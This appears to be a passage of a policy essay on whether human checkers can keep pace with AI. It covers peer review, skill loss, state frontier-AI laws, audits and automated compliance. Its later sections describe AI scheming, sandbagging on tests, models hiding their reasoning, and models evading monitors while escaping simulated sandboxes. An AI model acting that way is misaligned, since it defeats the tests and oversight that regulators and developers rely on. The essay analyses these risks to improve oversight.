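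A rough calculation shows how much AI-assisted checking could increase review capacity. Suppose a referee spends six hours on a paper, three checking the analysis, one looking for signs of fabrication and two deciding whether the result matters. If software did all the checking of the analysis perfectly, referees could handle twice as many papers. If it also caught every fabrication, they could handle three times as many. To handle more than that, they would have to let software decide whether results matter. Submissions to arXiv nearly doubled in two years. Growth at that rate would use up doubled capacity in about two years and tripled capacity in a little over three.

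### Loss of reviewing skill

The calculation also assumes that referees stay as good as they are now. Gan and Gan argue, citing evidence from medicine and aviation, that reviewers who leave routine checking to software may lose the ability to do it themselves.

In a study at several colonoscopy centers, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before the centers introduced AI-assisted detection and in 22.4% of unassisted procedures afterward. The study was observational, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have tried less hard when they knew the AI was off.

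In simulator tests, airline pilots who relied on automation retained their skill at controlling the plane by hand better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In a study of 126 pilots, recent practice predicted how well they flew a precision approach better than total flying experience did. If reviewing is similar, a long career will not protect referees who have stopped checking papers without AI, and their judgment may decline sooner than their routine technique.

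Gan and Gan use a model to explain why a sensible institution might let this happen. Better software reduces what an extra hour of human practice adds while the software works, so the institution pays for less practice. In their illustration, an organization with excellent software catches 99.3% of errors in normal times, while one with weaker software catches 86.8%. When the software first fails, the organization with excellent software catches only 21.5%, while the other, whose staff kept practicing, catches 75%.

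These numbers are invented, and even with them, better software isn't a bad choice. Even if staff never recovered their skills, the first organization would still catch more errors overall unless its software were down almost a fifth of the time. A journal could also wait for an outage to end. The more serious danger for a review institution is software that keeps running but misses a new kind of flaw, such as a hidden instruction in a figure, because reviewers who no longer look for themselves would have no reason to suspect a problem.

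Retraining is too slow to be an emergency plan. Suppose an institution always needs 100 experts who can check without help, a tenth of its experts lose that ability each year, and new training adds no one until the fourth year. The institution would have to start with 137 such experts, according to Gan and Gan's formula.

Some industries set a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of plane within the past 90 days, and a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts, or five twelve-hour ones, every quarter. Such rules may achieve little if nobody monitors them. The Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often, but government auditors found three years later that the agency could not tell how often pilots did so.

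A patent office could set a similar minimum. If AI halved the 19 hours that an average application takes, and examiners still did every tenth application without it, the office would decide about 9% fewer applications than if it used AI on all of them. Examiners would stay in practice, and the office could later run the AI on the applications they had done alone to see what the examiners and the AI had each missed.

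## What AI developers must show, and who can check it

A drug company can't sell a drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, but an AI developer can usually release a model without anyone's permission. State laws mostly require developers of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. Unread drug applications hold up drugs, but a model can come out even if nobody reads its safety report, so no backlog shows that readers have fallen behind.

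### What developers have to submit

Three states have such laws. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table also lists two federal arrangements.

| Demand | What the developer supplies | Who receives it | What is known about staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | The public gets the first two, the Office of Emergency Services the rest | Eight posts, in an estimate for an earlier draft |
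| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same kind of framework and model report, incident reports within 72 hours | The public and a state oversight office | A new office that can also write rules |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus an annual outside audit from 2028 | The public, the state's emergency agency and its attorney general | The agency can bill developers for its costs |
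| White House commitments | An internal safety team and an outside auditor, by December 31, 2026 | The auditor | Private auditors |
| Federal access before release, under a June 2026 order | The model itself, up to 30 days early | Federal officials | Undisclosed |

A safety framework explains how a developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and what the developer does if it could. Illinois defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

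In California, developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Late amendments made the summaries confidential, as a California Legislature analysis explains. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited reporting of some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. The narrower reporting rule gives officials fewer reports to read, but they may learn of a dangerous weakness only after it has hurt somebody.

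According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the state's Justice Department estimated that it would need eight people, including lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, at about $2 million a year. The estimate seems to predate the decision to send reports to the emergency office instead. Apart from some outside consultants, nobody on the list would clearly be able to rerun a safety test.

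New York requires the same frameworks and model reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main difference is that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can make rules, so it could ask more precise questions as it learns which answers are useful.

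Neither state's final law kept outside audits. An earlier version of California's bill would have delayed them until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Illinois does require them, starting in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that this leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

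Under Illinois SB 315, an auditor checks whether an AI developer has obeyed the law, which includes following its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. This verification is limited, because a developer that follows a weak framework could pass.

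The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars payments that depend on the findings, but a developer that disliked a strict auditor could still hire a more lenient one the next year. That version entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, although the developer may restrict note-taking and require them to read the materials on its premises.

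The White House commitments are voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

Early access is the only one of these demands that gives officials the model instead of a description of it. It is nominally voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The government would not explain how the arrangement works as of early November, according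 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the testers have enough people or time.

### Why ask for more

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and they have reasons to withhold some of what they know. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice will have little to disclose. A legal duty to assess and record risks gives companies a reason to keep records, because having none then breaks the law.

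Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a government that must meet a very high standard of proof before it regulates may never be able to, because much of the evidence is inside companies that it has no power to question. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more proof to delay regulation until long after the public needed it. Both points respond to opponents of earlier AI bills, who often said that nobody had shown the harms to be real. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter predecessor of SB 53, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence.

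These historical dangers all turned out to be real, so they can't show how often a demand for proof has prevented a useless rule. But the argument doesn't depend on these cases. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with their models. They consider it a bad reason to postpone duties to register models, assess risks or report incidents, because if those duties prove unnecessary, the result is mostly extra paperwork.

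Unnecessary paperwork does little damage if officials can deal with it quickly. Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, including model registrations, which an official might process in ten minutes, and company risk assessments, which could take months to check properly. The first measure on their list is government institutes that can evaluate AI systems, and much of the value of the other 14 depends on it.

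### If compliance costs almost nothing

Companies often object that rules like these are expensive to follow. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, the law professor Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will bring compliance costs so close to zero that lawmakers can ignore them and argue about whether a rule does any good. The EU's AI Act, for example, mainly requires companies to gather information, analyze it and write it up, all of which language models do well.

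He is referring only to office work. A ban on facial recognition would still force the police to investigate crimes in other ways, and a rule that makes a company's board discuss a risk would still take up the directors' time. He also warns that lawmakers may write needlessly complicated rules once machines can follow them. He answers skeptics who think AI makes too many mistakes for compliance work by saying that such unreliable AI would clearly need regulation. But compliance would then still be expensive, so the objection he wanted to remove would return.

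In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) suggest that legislators pass a rule now but have it take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work. One of them generally favors AI regulation and the other is wary of it, but both hope to use falling compliance costs to settle disputes over when to regulate.

In one example, a law restricts the export of AI models that would help an amateur engineer a pathogen. The law takes effect a month after the secretary of commerce finds that an automated test can identify such models for at most $10,000 per model. The test may wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones.

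This example is better than the general idea because the test would also reduce the work of checking. A tool that only wrote developers' reports would leave officials with just as much to read. But proving that the test works would be difficult. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, researchers would need to see it catch every one of about 300 models known to be dangerous. They could train hundreds of dangerous variants, but these might be easier to recognize than a model made by someone else.

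O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous ability could arrive before the compliance tool that triggers the rule. Their shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), argues that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous. They also concede that an official who opposed regulation could delay the finding that such a tool exists for years.

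The same article points out that companies often file inaccurate or outdated information and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account. Cheaper compliance could improve the filings, since a program can update a report every day. It won't give agencies more staff to check whether the reports are accurate, although O'Keefe and Frazier expect governments to automate part of their own work too.

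Documents also become weaker evidence when nobody has to work on them. Ohm cites reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Companies do these assessments partly to make employees think about what could go wrong. If a program fills in the form, the company has the same document, but perhaps nobody has thought about the risks. Like the editor in Achim's model, a regulator who responds by asking for a longer assessment will have more to read without learning more.

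### Four months of work on one safety case

A recent review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how long careful checking can take. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this one, DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

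*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four months of full-time work combined. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. Two of them then checked every step of the argument for gaps. The team also listed ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counterarguments.

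The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm or explained whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on those tests, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that Gemini was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the tests.

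The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight's loss is well below the reviewers' own financial threshold of $1 billion for severe harm. Both incidents show that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous change, but they were accidents, and a saboteur might find it harder to get such a change through.

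Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe. This helps counter a developer's bias in its own favor, but it also tends to produce a long list of faults. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had relied on the case when it released Gemini or had written it only as research.

The reviewers spent some of their time reconstructing things that DeepMind had not published, such as a description of the system and an analysis of how it could do harm. They write that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. Some extra requirements for developers would therefore reduce reviewers' work. A definition of severe harm, for example, might take a developer an hour to write and a reviewer a minute to read, and without it the reviewer has to guess what the developer is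 trying to prove.

A government would need roughly eight full-time specialists to do reviews like this routinely if each of the six companies in the White House agreement released four major models a year. One review per release would take 96 months of work a year. DeepMind's own safety framework covers three kinds of risk, and reviewing a separate safety case for each would raise the number of specialists to 24.

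Even if each specialist cost $1 million a year, the total would be $4 million per company, less than 1% of the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. Illinois can already charge developers for the cost of administering its law. Finding 24 qualified people who don't already work for one of the companies would probably be harder than paying them.

Federal testers with 30 days would need four people working full time just to match the effort of this review, which was a single round. Overloaded patent examiners and appeals judges tended to make the easiest decision, and for testers who haven't finished in time, that would be to let the release go ahead.

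### Can checking keep up with AI research?

AI developers increasingly use AI in their own research, including safety research. This could create a shortage of checkers well beyond government offices, because the number of studies and safety analyses may grow much faster than the number of people qualified to check them. Each result would then get less scrutiny, or research would have to wait to be checked.

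The growth in the number of results is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates how much the world's capacity to run AI agents grew in the year to mid-2026, and Epoch expects that growth to slow. Much of the capacity serves customers, not researchers, so research output could have grown by much less than 4.6 times, or by more if newer models get more done with the same computing power. Research output has very likely grown faster than the number of people who can judge it.

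The supply of checkers looks limited for the next few years, as the delayed start of audits in Illinois suggests, but people from other fields may be able to add to it. Some of the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had never worked on one before, although all had strong technical or scientific backgrounds. Safety engineers from aviation or the car industry could probably learn this work faster than a university could train new specialists.

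Suppose the number of results grows 4.6-fold in a year and the number of checkers grows by 30%, about as fast as the number of area chairs at ICLR. A result that used to get ten hours of attention would then get less than three.

Many results don't need checking. If a release decision depends on only three of a thousand analyses, a government can examine those three and ignore the rest, much as Lemley wanted society to concentrate on the few patents that matter. But officials need to identify the three in advance. Otherwise, the developer could run a thousand analyses and submit the three most reassuring ones.

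Delaying research until reviewers have checked it also has disadvantages. The delay may hold back a better method for detecting deceptive models, and a developer that waits can fall behind competitors that don't.

Some people propose that AI do the checking, but to maintain ten hours' worth of scrutiny in this example, it would have to make each human hour about 3.5 times as productive. That is slightly more than the threefold gain from perfect checking software in the earlier calculation for journals. AI checkers have also done best when they could run code, which can't test some parts of a safety case, such as the claim that severe harm requires great stealth.

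Tests for hidden aims are harder still, because the model may recognize a test and respond to it strategically. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions.

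Those models were following instructions, so the result doesn't show that they would try to escape unprompted. But it does show that checkers are losing a convenient source of evidence, the model's written reasoning. A developer can easily supply a million pages of it, but those pages reveal less if the model can leave out the important parts. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. An AI checker might help search the pages, but a checker built from the same model might share any hidden aims the model had.

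The argument therefore doesn't apply to all research, because programs can recheck many results and people can ignore many others. It is strongest for evidence that a powerful model is safe to release, when that evidence depends on human judgment and the model might be hiding something. Work of this kind is a small share of AI research, but mistakes in it could do the most harm.

### Demands worth a checker's time

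More test results of the same kind would add little in such cases. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) explain why in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, which is mainly about AI systems that judge people. If two explanations predict the same observations, no number of those observations can show which one is true. A model that cannot deceive its testers and a model that hides its ability to deceive them could get the same scores on a thousand tests.

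Reviewers would do better to ask for a few tests that would probably give different results for a dangerous model and a harmless one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability and would hide it. A harmless model passes an ordinary safety test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to 19%. Ten passes would lower it to 13% if the tests were independent, and by less if a dangerous model could use the same trick to pass all of them. Passing a single test that a harmless model still passes 95% of the time, but a dangerous one only 10%, would lower it to under 3%, and reviewers would have one report to check instead of ten.

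Testers can estimate how well a test detects hidden abilities by training a copy of the model to hide a known ability and seeing whether the test finds it. The estimate may be too optimistic, because a model that learned to hide an ability during ordinary training might hide it better.

Developers should also have to say, before they run a test, what result would stop the release. State laws partly address this by requiring frameworks to describe the developer's thresholds. But Illinois lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose model failed a test could apparently loosen the threshold before explaining why. The state could prevent this by freezing the thresholds for each model before testing starts, and an official could check compliance by comparing the date the thresholds were frozen with the date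 testing began.

Setting thresholds in advance doesn't stop a developer from running 100 versions of a test and reporting only the best result, so reviewers, like journals, also need a complete log of the runs.

Outsiders should be able to rerun the experiments. DeepMind published its scheming tests, so other researchers can look for flaws in them and try them on other models. They would also need the same version of the model, the same settings and enough computing power to confirm the Gemini scores. Even a successful rerun doesn't show whether the tests measure what they are meant to.

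Independent testers can examine that question if they have enough access to design tests that the developer has never seen. The developer can't prepare the model for those tests, and AI can't write their results in advance. An auditor who may only read documents on the company's premises can't run such tests, and 30 days with a model may leave time only for tests prepared beforehand. If the state assigned the testers and paid them from fees on developers, a tester who found a serious problem would not have to worry about losing the client.
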